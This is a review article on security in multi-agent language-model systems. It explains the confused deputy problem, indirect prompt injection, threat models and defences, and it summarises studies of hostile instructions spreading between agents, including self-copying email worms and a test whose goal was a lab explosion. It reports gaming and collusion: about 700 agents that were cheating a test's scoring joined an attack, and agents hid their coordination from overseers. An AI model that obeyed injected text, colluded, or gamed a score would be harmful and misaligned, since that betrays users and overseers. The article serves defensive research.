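# Security of multi-agent workflows when one participant is adversarial

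## How agents share work, and how one of them can become hostile

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that run on language models, divide a job among themselves and share the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and some now connect several so that one agent's output becomes another's input. Because these agents act on text they receive from one another, an attacker who controls one agent, or only something it reads, may be able to cause actions that only a different agent can perform.

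### Agents, tools and hand-offs

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function that the program lets the model call, such as a database query, a web search or a function that sends email. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome, then repeats these steps. The model produces only output. The surrounding software, called the "harness", turns that output into actions and turns the outcomes back into input. The harness can also stop at set points and ask a person for approval.

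Tools make a bad output more dangerous because the model can act on it without a person. A chatbot without tools can only write a harmful email, but the same model with an email function can send it. Actions that need special permission, such as sending private data, running code or approving a change, are called privileged actions. Most of the harm in this field comes from an agent performing one for the wrong person. The "observe" step also matters because whatever a tool returns is added to the text the model uses to choose its next action.

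Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when each can be addressed separately and their outputs can affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, defines them by the interaction between agents rather than the number of models. Five agents that share one underlying model therefore count as five participants, while a single agent that consults several models internally counts as one. Agents can also be linked without exchanging messages, and Reid and colleagues include the case where one agent writes a file that another reads.

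The most common arrangement in the security literature uses an orchestrator. As Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *OMNI-LEAK*, this agent divides a task, assigns each part to a specialist agent, and combines the results. Each transfer of a message, task or result is called a hand-off. Only the orchestrator has information about the whole system, and a specialist has no information that the others exist. Naik and colleagues point out that a compromised specialist therefore lacks the context to do much damage elsewhere, but the whole system depends on the orchestrator staying reliable.

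Multi-agent workflows are less common than the volume of research might suggest, at least in the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026. They found that few organisations deliberately connect agents across business functions. The main exception was coding assistants, which already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also had a router that handed each query to a specialist agent, usually with the whole original context and only one agent active at a time. Productivity agents also interacted unintentionally through shared documents, calendars and code.

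The infrastructure for deliberately connecting agents already exists, though. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents connect to tools, data sources and applications. Agent-to-agent protocols, the best known of which is Agent2Agent (A2A), standardise how agents from different makers find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists production uses in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, and more than 150 organisations that support the standard. The foundation hosts A2A and has an interest in stressing its adoption, so its list does not really contradict the more cautious survey. A2A's first stable version, from March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to the "cards" on which agents advertise their abilities. A signature helps an agent establish which agent it is dealing with, but that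 agent may still pass along text from any source.

### A normal run

A small example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows most of the problems discussed later. The system built for the paper has three agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a messaging agent. A user asks the orchestrator to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarizing all job applicants' information.

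| Agent | What it can do | What it receives | What it hands back or on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Call the other two agents and summarise text | The user's request | A request for the records, then a summary with an instruction to send it |
| Database agent | Query the applicant database | The request for the records | The records |
| Messaging agent | Send Slack messages and emails | The summary and the instruction to send it to Julie | A confirmation |

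The orchestrator first asks the database agent for the complete applicant information. The database agent runs one query and returns the result. The orchestrator then has a language model condense the records to one line per person. In the experiment, these were three fictional applicants, each with a job title and years of experience. The orchestrator puts the summary in an instruction to the messaging agent, which sends Julie a single Slack message and reports back, and the workflow ends.

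Peters-Gill and colleagues call this pattern "agent-as-tool". The orchestrator calls a specialist as it would call a search function, and the specialist treats the orchestrator as its user. They formally describe such a system as a set of agents, a tree recording which agent may call which, and a set of tools for each agent. If A0 is the orchestrator, A1 the database agent and A2 the messaging agent, the tree has two edges, (A0, A1) and (A0, A2). These edges define the system's topology, or which agents can communicate with each other. Since no edge joins A1 to A2, anything that travels from the database to the outside world has to pass through the orchestrator.

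The permissions stop the agent that reads the records from sending messages, and stop the messaging agent from reading the database directly. But the task itself requires the orchestrator to pass private information between them, and the messaging agent has an email tool that this task never uses.

An agent's permissions can also depend on who is using it. Naik and colleagues built a system that also has a database agent and a notification agent. Its database agent can reach private data only when the user has the right to see it. For anyone else, the agent cannot retrieve the data or even detect that it exists, so an outsider cannot get private data by logging in and asking, however cleverly. An attacker therefore has a reason to get text in front of the agent while someone with the right privileges is using it.

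### How reading turns into obeying

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the model reads for a task, such as a web page, an email or a database entry, and may have no access to the system.

Indirect prompt injection got its name from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a model was the person using it. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, along with code-completion tools and applications they built themselves. In one case, a browser's sidebar assistant read the page the user had open and was steered by text on it that the user could not see. They also described delivering attacks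 by email and through public code repositories. They compared the risk to running untrusted code, since a model that acts on the text it retrieves treats that text a bit like a program. The models they tested are long out of date, but agents now read far more outside content than Bing Chat did and have more tools.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a case like the applicant example. A recruiter's system has a model score each CV against the job requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this just by applying for the job, and applicants write most of the text in an applicant database.

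David C argues that a model can't be relied on to ignore such a line because language models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ended up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which gives the database engine the command and the user's values separately, so that it never interprets a value as a command. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can mark some of the tokens as data, or train the model to give instructions priority. Both make attacks harder, but neither creates a boundary that the model is bound to respect.

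Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a mathematical claim. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted instructions or from untrusted content, with the two equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any observer could achieve is

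P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. TV is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all, so any overlap leaves some error that no amount of cleverness removes. For the vectors with which a model starts, overlap is certain. Words like "the" and "should" occur in both kinds of text, and the model gives each word the same starting vector wherever it came from.

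Pant and colleagues also argue that training cannot guarantee that a model will make the same decisions about tools and refusals however an attacker expresses the same content. The attacker can vary the text in endlessly many ways, such as by using odd characters or adding meaningless text, while training covers only a finite number of these variations.

The theorem rules out a *guarantee* from inside a model of this kind, which is a narrower claim than "prompt injection is unsolvable". Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that trusted and untrusted text overlap deeper inside the model, where representations also reflect position and context. The formula gives the rate at which the best observer would confuse the two sources, not the rate at which attacks succeed. If TV were 0.99, that observer would guess wrong once in 200 times. The theorem does not cover designs that enforce the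 separation by construction, for instance by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or by leaving the decision about a tool call to an external program that the model does not control. Anyone who builds an agent can use an external program this way, because the harness is ordinary software.

### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers call the underlying problem the confused deputy problem, a term that predates language models by decades. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

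The name comes from a story that Hardy calls "nearly true". *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates users' code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could have the compiler write debugging output to a file of their choice. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the company gave it permission to write files in its own system directory, which also held the billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the company's billing information because the compiler had permission to write there.

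It is hard to find the faulty line of code in this story. Hardy considers the obvious repairs, such as having the compiler check for forbidden file names, but each either misses cases or breaks legitimate uses. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to state which it was using for a given request. Hardy preferred to use a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

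The messaging agent in the applicant example is a deputy in this sense, because it uses its authority to send messages on the basis of text whose origin it cannot check. Hardy's compiler did what the user had openly asked, but under the wrong authority, and better bookkeeping of permissions would have stopped it. An agent can have the same problem, but its model may also mistake data for a command, which the compiler never did, and so misread whose request it is carrying out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason, and recommends that designers limit what a confused model can do instead of counting on a cure for the confusion. One rule of thumb in the article is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly to the applicant example, this rule would leave an agent that has just read a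 stranger's application with only a stranger's right to send messages, and Julie would not get her summary.

### Where an adversary can start

An adversarial participant is a member of the workflow that an attacker controls or that hostile content has turned against the workflow. The attacker may start outside the workflow, and Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions.

The first is outside content, where the attacker controls a document, web page or service that the system will read, as the candidate did with the doctored CV. Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked their applicant system this way, by planting an instruction in the database.

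The attacker may also be an authorised user, such as an employee who can talk to the orchestrator but has no right to see applicants' records. Access rules like those Naik and colleagues used are designed specifically to stop this kind of attacker.

A member adversary controls one or more of the agents. If the employer had bought its database agent from a dishonest supplier, that agent could obtain the records without any trick, because its job is to read them, and it could also return false ones. This adversary is in a stronger position than one who hijacks an honest agent with injected text, since a hijacked agent still runs its original model under its original instructions and may well behave normally on the next task.

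The last position is shared infrastructure: the router that delivers messages, a common memory store, the logs, or the monitoring system. Yang and colleagues also put the coordinator here, so an attacker who fully controlled it would belong in this group rather than among the ordinary members.

An attacker's position alone is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A threat model, the statement of what a system is supposed to withstand, also has to specify what the attacker can alter. A dishonest member that can only send messages may pose a completely different threat from one that can also change the routing, write to shared memory or delegate authority. It also matters how many members act together and how long the attack lasts, since a hostile instruction saved in a memory store can affect later conversations.

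The threat model must also name whom the system protects and what it protects for them. The applicants might need their details to reach only Julie, while Julie needs the summary to be complete and true. If a dishonest database agent drops a candidate from the list, the summary is incomplete but no details leak, so a test that checks only for leaks would record a pass. Yang and colleagues add that many evaluations keep all these conditions fixed during a run, while deployed systems may start new agents, reroute messages and grant or revoke permissions as they run.

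An agent can become hostile without an attacker behind it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI-evaluation group METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, covers OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack grew out of their attempts to cheat the test's scoring, not anything an outsider had planted.

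## Four views of where the risk lies

Researchers broadly agree on how hostile text can compromise an agent, but they disagree about where defenders should focus: the model, the connections between agents, the ordinary software around the model, or the group's ability to catch a bad member. Few people recommend only one of these. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, train their models to resist attack but warn against relying on that training alone.

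### Harden the agent

One view is that most multi-agent attacks are a form of prompt injection. The hostile text comes from another agent instead of a web page, but it still does harm only if a model treats it as an instruction.

Developers' writing can reflect this view without stating it so bluntly. In its framework for trustworthy agents, Anthropic names two threats when discussing how agents should deal with other agents and systems. Attackers may trick an agent through prompt injection or exploit weaknesses in its tools or sub-agents (agents it starts to do part of a job).

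*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude acts on (Anthropic, the business deploying the model and the user). A Claude orchestrator also counts as a principal for its sub-agents, so they can take instructions from it, but it should treat whatever they send back only as information. If a sub-agent's reply contains an instruction, the orchestrator should note that fact and continue doing what its own principals asked.

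In the applicant example, suppose someone plants an instruction in the database to email the records to a stranger. The database agent returns it with the other records, and the orchestrator should treat it as an odd piece of applicant data. But the rule depends heavily on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator follows the instruction, the messaging agent receives it from its legitimate principal and has much less reason to be suspicious.

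Developers therefore train models to hold to such rules under attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defending models earned a reward for resisting the attack while still completing the original task. The second condition matters because a model can look secure by refusing to do things. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6.

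OpenAI argues for automating this because human red-teamers find useful attacks, but too few to train a model on. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company had already used automated red-teaming on its browser agent to find and patch exploits before criminals used them.

The best argument for this view is probably that many agents run on a small number of models, so improving one model protects every hand-off it reads, including those in systems whose builders never thought about security. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) offers some practical support. It reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows about fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents training as sufficient. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that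 even training, monitoring of live traffic and outside red-teaming together are no guarantee.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) locates the risk in the interactions between agents. It calls security in these systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, so testing each agent alone is not enough to certify the system.

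They trace this to how agents interact. Agents hold different private information, and a network can magnify a small disturbance. Agents also share state, such as files or a common memory, which helps them coordinate, but an attacker can write to it too. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that an overseer who reads every message may still miss agents plotting together, because they can hide their coordination in innocent-looking text.

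Yang and colleagues illustrate this view by following one attack from start to finish. Hostile content enters from outside, honest agents relay it, and it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Every local check passes. The system may accept the input, the intermediate task looks reasonable, and the last agent gets its request from a sender entitled to make it. The violation becomes clear only when someone traces the request back to its origin. One of the agents did mistake data for an instruction, as those who favor hardening the agent can point out, but a test of the last agent alone would find no fault.

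Microsoft Research argues in *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) that the reliability of an individual agent does not predict how a network of agents will behave. It bases this on attacks against an internal platform with more than 100 agents. A model developer can hold both this view and the previous one. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into failures of the whole system, with no attacker involved.

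The case is stronger when the agents belong to different organisations. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that an agent that is harmless on its own may leak secrets once an untrusted peer sends it messages. The organisations may have no common policy, no shared way to verify identities and no joint log for reconstructing what happened. Ko and colleagues want the field to pause large-scale deployment across organisations until it has solved these problems.

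Reid and colleagues divide the same concern into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. A company controls fewer of the possible failures at each successive tier, and hardening its own agent does not stop a failure from starting in someone else's agent.

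*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is an early catalogue of risks of this kind, produced for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Listing possible threats is a sensible way to design defences early, but it is weak evidence of how often those threats will occur. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, for example, openly aim to anticipate threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet observed. Yang and colleagues also caution that interaction doesn't always make a system less secure, and that the same architecture may raise or lower the risk depending on its models, its protocols and what it has to protect.

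### Put the security outside the model

Other researchers assume that someone will always be able to manipulate a model. Pant and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think so, arguing that instructions and data are inseparable. Despite its investment in training, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI also admitted that deterministic guarantees, meaning ones that hold every time, are "challenging".

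If attackers can sometimes persuade a model to misbehave, its actions should be controlled by software that is not open to persuasion. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has argued along these lines for years. Vitaly Shmatikov's group at Cornell Tech works on what it calls control-flow hijacking, in which hostile content changes which agents and tools a system calls, and in what order. CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a program before the system reads any untrusted data, also reflects this view.

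Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple version of the reasoning. A system is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A builder can remove one of these without improving the model. In the applicant system, the database agent has the private data and reads text that strangers wrote, while the messaging agent can send information out. Neither agent has all three, but the workflow does, so a builder who checked the agents one at a time would miss the problem.

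OpenAI uses a similar scheme from traditional security engineering. An attacker needs a "source", some way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The company expects the worker to believe a few customers who lie, so it limits the loss with ordinary software that caps refunds without having to judge who is lying. OpenAI reports that filters designed to recognise malicious text usually miss fully developed attacks. In its view, spotting such an attack amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

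Multi-agent systems complicate this because the source and the sink may be in different agents. The software then needs provenance, a record of where information came from and who may use it for what. Yang and colleagues point out that a system can lose this record in an ordinary step such as summarising. The orchestrator's summary of the applicants' records, for example, doesn't show that strangers wrote the originals.

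Ko and colleagues think this is a deep obstacle, since a model mixes its inputs so thoroughly that no label survives inside it. A strict tracker outside the model can get around that by treating everything the model writes after reading a stranger's text as if the stranger had written it. But it would then mark the summary for Julie as untrusted, and the system would have to block the message or ask a person. ChatGPT has a narrower safeguard of this type, Safe Url. When it detects that the assistant is about to send a third party something learned in the conversation, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

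According to Yang and colleagues, these controls give their strongest guarantees when the relevant messages and tool calls pass through the monitor, and hidden channels or unmonitored side effects remain hard to govern.

### Let the group police itself

The dishonest database agent violates no permission when it drops a candidate from the list. To detect the omission, the system needs a second source of information, which other agents might provide.

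Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In 1982 Leslie Lamport and colleagues posed the Byzantine generals problem, which asks how honest members of a group can agree when some members lie. The classical condition is that the number of hostile members, f, must be less than a third of the total, n:

f < n/3

A group of n members, f of them hostile, can't wait for everyone to answer because the hostile members may never reply, so it has to decide on n − f answers. The missing answers might come from honest members whose messages are late, so up to f of the answers received could still be false. The remaining n − 2f honest answers outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. A group of seven can therefore tolerate at most two hostile members. Yang and colleagues use three hostile members among seven to show where the classical guarantee no longer holds.

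Researchers who work on detection try to find the hostile agent and isolate it. Yang and colleagues review such systems, including G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, which look for suspicious patterns in who communicates with whom, what the messages contain or how an agent has behaved before. Other designs reduce an agent's influence as trust in it falls.

This approach is attractive because a detector doesn't have to understand the attack if the hostile agent stands out from the others. It may also suit settings where agents belong to different companies, because each agent can check what the others tell it even if no one has the power to install a monitor that every message must pass through.

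The weak point is the assumption that checking agents make mistakes independently. Suppose each of three agents misses a hostile message one time in ten, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority misses the message 2.8% of the time. If all three run on the same model and the same wording fools them all, the majority misses it 10% of the time, the same as a single checker. Anthropic expects agents in similar circumstances to behave much more alike than people would, so that many are likely to make the same bad decision.

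An attacker can also try to raise the share of hostile agents. Ko and colleagues note that colluding agents from several organisations may outvote an honest minority. Yang and colleagues argue that where anyone can add agents, a claim about what fraction of hostile members a system can tolerate is incomplete until the system has rules about who counts as a member.

### What interaction contributes to a failure

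Part of this dispute comes from the ambiguity of "a multi-agent failure," which can mean any failure in a multi-agent system or only one that happened because of it. Yang and colleagues separate the two by asking which of four roles interaction played.

An *inherited* failure would happen in much the same way without interaction between agents. For example, a doctored CV might persuade a screening agent to recommend its author, but the agent would have made the same recommendation working alone.

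Interaction *amplifies* a failure when it makes an already possible failure more likely, further-reaching, longer-lasting or more harmful. For example, if the screening agent saves its mistaken judgement to a shared memory, the agents that schedule interviews and draft offers could rely on it for weeks and make a series of bad decisions.

A failure is *composition-induced* when it appears only once someone combines the agents or their steps. For example, one agent may tell staff the salary for each job title, and another may tell them who holds each title. Each answer is acceptable on its own, but together they reveal the salary of anyone who is the only person with their title.

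A failure is *structurally multi-agent* when the property under attack exists only among several agents. Collusion is the standard case. If a company requires two agents to approve a code change independently and they secretly coordinate, they break the independence the rule was meant to secure, which can exist only between two or more agents.

The test for the first three roles is to remove the relation under study, keep everything else the same and see what changes. Let p₁ be the failure rate with the relation and p₀ the rate without it.

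| Role of interaction | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Inherited | p₁ is about equal to p₀ |
| Amplified | p₁ is greater than p₀, and p₀ is above zero; or the harm grows in reach, duration or severity |
| Composition-induced | p₁ is above zero and p₀ is zero |
| Structurally multi-agent | p₀ has no meaning, so the comparison must keep several agents and vary how they relate |

Those who want to harden the agent expect most failures to be inherited, while those who locate the risk between agents expect the other three roles to matter a good deal. Interaction might also push p₁ below p₀, as those who trust a group to protect itself hope.

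Whether a failure looks composition-induced or inherited can depend on the comparison. Suppose an instruction planted in the applicant database causes the records to leave the company. Cutting the link to the messaging agent stops the leak, so the failure looks composition-induced. But if a single agent that could both read the database and send email replaced all three agents, it might leak the records just as readily, and the failure would look inherited. Both comparisons are legitimate. A builder can use the first to decide which connection to guard and the second to learn whether splitting the job among agents made matters worse. A claim that a risk is "really" multi-agent therefore means little until its author names the comparison. In their audit of evaluations, Yang and colleagues found that only six of the 21 works on inherited or amplified effects had also run the attack on a single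 agent.

### Where the views part

The views make different predictions on six questions. Their proponents have not committed to every entry below, and many entries are inferences from the reasons the proponents give.

| Question | Harden the agent | Secure the interactions | Control from outside the model | Let the group police itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a hostile instruction spread? | It dies out as each model gets harder to fool | It can spread in ways that tests of single agents miss | The text may spread, but it cannot trigger a forbidden action | Other agents notice the carrier and isolate it |
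| Can a weak agent borrow a stronger one's authority? | Rarely, if the stronger agent treats messages as information | Yes, because each hand-off looks legitimate to its receiver | Yes, unless software ties each action to the original user's rights | Less often, if a second agent must approve |
| Does private information leak during cooperation? | Mainly when an attacker fools an agent | Also when every agent follows its own rules | Not through channels that the software tracks | Yes at first, though the group can stop a repeat |
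| Can a group's judgement be trusted? | About as far as its models can | No, because an attacker can manufacture agreement | Permissions cannot settle it, so limit what a decision can trigger | Yes, with few enough hostile members and independent errors |
| Do better models solve the problem? | Largely | No, and better models may also collude better | They reduce it but never to zero | They help if they check better without all failing alike |
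| Do local defences add up to a secure system? | Mostly | No | Only if they cover every route to the harm | The group can survive some insecure members |

Some of these disagreements, including the one about spread, are narrower than they look. Suppose each agent that receives a hostile message has a one-in-ten chance of obeying it and passing it on, independently of the others. The message then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through three agents in a row, which favours hardening the agent. But if each agent that obeys writes to twenty others, it recruits two more on average, and the message can keep spreading through a large network. The two cases differ only in the topology and the number of messages, since the model is equally hard to fool in both.

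Outside controls and group checking have nearly opposite strengths in preventing leaks and protecting collective judgement. Software can block a secret from leaving even if no one has detected that an agent is lying, but it can't verify that the answers it permits are true. Agents can correct a false answer by voting, though a vote can't undo the leak of a secret that one of them has already sent.

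Changes in p₁ and p₀ as models improve would distinguish the views most directly. If both fell towards zero across many kinds of failure, the case for hardening the agent would be very strong. If p₀ fell while p₁ stayed high, the remaining risk would lie in the interactions between agents, and further tests of single agents would make the workflow seem safer than it is.

Yang and colleagues observe that blocking one step of an attack with a local defence doesn't protect the system if another route to the same harm stays open. The messaging agent in the applicant example can send both emails and Slack messages, so an attacker could still use Slack even if the guard on the email tool were perfect. Only experiments can show how often real systems leave such a route open.

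## Whether a hostile instruction spreads from agent to agent

A hostile instruction spreads when one agent accepts it and passes it on, and the next agent treats it as legitimate. Any of these steps can fail. The first agent may refuse the instruction, or it may obey but send the next agent a summary that leaves the instruction out. The next agent may also receive the instruction intact and ignore it.

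A hostile instruction can fail to spread at each hand-off, so agents deeper in a workflow should be harder to reach. Suppose an instruction must survive three hand-offs to reach the agent that can send email, and it has a 50% chance of surviving each one. If the hand-offs are independent, the instruction gets through in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of attempts.

In real workflows, the outcomes of hand-offs depend on each other. Agents that share a model tend to fall for the same wording, whether they are checking a message or passing it on. If half of an attacker's messages fooled every agent and the other half fooled none, the end-to-end rate would be 50%, not the 12.5% expected if hand-offs were independent. Agents may also read the original message in a shared history, so it can still spread after one agent refuses it. Dependence can also help the defender. An agent that rewords a message may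 remove what made it persuasive, so that later hand-offs succeed less often than the first.

### The 2024 demonstrations

Three research groups showed in 2024 that a hostile instruction could spread from agent to agent, all using models that are now obsolete. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a self-copying attack on email assistants that file incoming mail and search it when they draft new messages. An assistant filed the hostile email, later retrieved it as background for an outgoing message, and included it in that message, which carried it to the next person's assistant. The models were Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, according to a summary by the security vendor Moonlock, *Zero-click worm can exploit ChatGPT, Gemini, and other AI tools*.

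In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to one million agents running LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one of each pair picked an image from its memory and asked the other about it. The researchers put a specially altered image in one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly every agent was behaving harmfully.

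Their mathematical model gives a condition under which such spread dies out. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Half the agents ask questions in each round, and a new carrier appears only when a carrier questions an agent that doesn't have the image, so

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

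If the infection rate β is no more than twice the recovery rate γ, the share of agents carrying the image, c, falls to zero. Otherwise it settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, it would settle at a third, while raising γ to 0.3 would end the spread. A defence can therefore let some hand-offs through as long as agents recover quickly enough. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets this condition. Their set-up also favoured the attacker, since every agent ran the same model and any agent could meet any other.

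*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a setup closer to an office workflow. It used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in a line of agents, where the first read a document and later ones summarised or edited the result. In one version every agent saw the full message history, and in the other each saw only part of it. The attack succeeded about 20% less often in the second version, which Lee and Tiwari attributed to a single resisting agent being enough to stop the instruction from spreading. With a full history, the instruction could reach an agent even after the one before it had ignored it.

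Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Special symbols that set agents' text apart from the user's stopped every attack at first, but a revised attack got past them 76% of the time. The label and the symbols together stopped every attack the researchers tried, but they wrote these attacks by hand and expected automatically generated ones to be harder to stop.

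### What it costs to stop the spread

An agent that refuses every unusual request from other agents is safe from hostile instructions, but it is not much help with shared work. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents: a manager, a robotics technician and five specialists in areas such as data analysis and the research literature. Their legitimate task was to improve the crystal quality of a porous material.

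After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of the five specialists a hostile instruction that would make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They did not send it to the manager, which had authority over the others, or to the technician, which they expected to obey at once without passing it on. A run ended when an agent ordered the dangerous reaction, when the agents stopped talking, or when they reached a message limit.

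Peigné and colleagues tested four defences, applying each to all seven agents. Two were safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before anything else. The "passive" version told agents to look out for suspicious requests, and the "active" version also told them to alert the other agents. The other two defences were "vaccines", false memories of receiving a hostile request and handling it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also warned the others. The false memories described unrelated incidents, such as a request to ship the laboratory's microscopes to a stranger, so they didn't reveal the test.

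For each defence, and for no defence at all, the researchers ran 36 simulations on each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, using 12 different hostile messages. To measure cooperation they ran a separate experiment, giving agents harmless but odd instructions and counting how often they complied. The averages across models were:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless instructions followed |
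|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The passive safety instructions reduced cooperation by about 35 percentage points and the active ones by about 26. The vaccines caused no measurable reduction on average, so the "tax" in the paper's title seems to come from particular defences and may not be a general consequence of security. The best three defences differ too little in safety to be ranked, since each average has a standard error of about two points.

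The results also varied widely between models. With either kind of instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but its compliance with harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% (passive) or 16.7% (active). GPT-3.5 Turbo caused more explosions with the instructions than without them, although with only 36 runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half its runs with or without the passive vaccine.

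Following odd instructions is a rough measure of cooperation, since a sensible colleague might well question a strange request. Peigné and colleagues didn't measure whether the defences slowed the research. They also used fairly simple attacks and didn't revise them to get around the vaccines. They expected that the technician would have obeyed a hostile instruction sent to it directly, but they didn't test this. If they were right, the attack was less likely to succeed when sent indirectly, and spread mattered because it let an attacker who couldn't contact the technician reach it through other agents.

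### One message, six agents

In a test it described in April 2026, Microsoft Research used agents with much more history. More than 100 agents ran on its internal platform, each acting for a particular person. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes, so they kept working without anyone prompting them. They posted in a forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, exchanged currency and traded goods. By the time of the test, they had weeks of past conversations, and each had a reputation based on the others' votes. The platform's basic safeguards included a 30-minute delay between posts, limits on tool use, and restrictions on agents with low reputations.

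The researchers sent only one message, which asked an agent to disclose its owner's private data and pass the request to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so, each choosing the next recipient itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then they had made over 100 model calls, all billed to the victims.

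Microsoft Research's report is good evidence that a hostile message can spread on a platform with recent models and ordinary safeguards, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It describes one successful chain through six agents, without saying how many attempts failed or which models the six ran on. The platform let any agent message any other, so an attacker could presumably have written to all six directly. The leaks would then count as inherited failures, which interaction amplified by saving the attacker the effort of writing to each agent and by increasing the bill.

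Caution also spread among agents on the platform. One agent's statement on privacy became a top post, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research takes this as an early sign that a network can become more resistant, though only a few agents started it. It recommends limiting how far and how fast messages travel, and quarantining suspected outbreaks. Other tests on the platform covered false consensus and damaged reputations, which are relevant to whether a group can judge its members.

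### Measuring each hop

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates that the Microsoft case lacks. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on. To find effective ones, the researchers had a language model write candidates and repeatedly revise those that spread best. Because the results describe messages selected for their ability to spread, ordinary hostile text would probably spread less.

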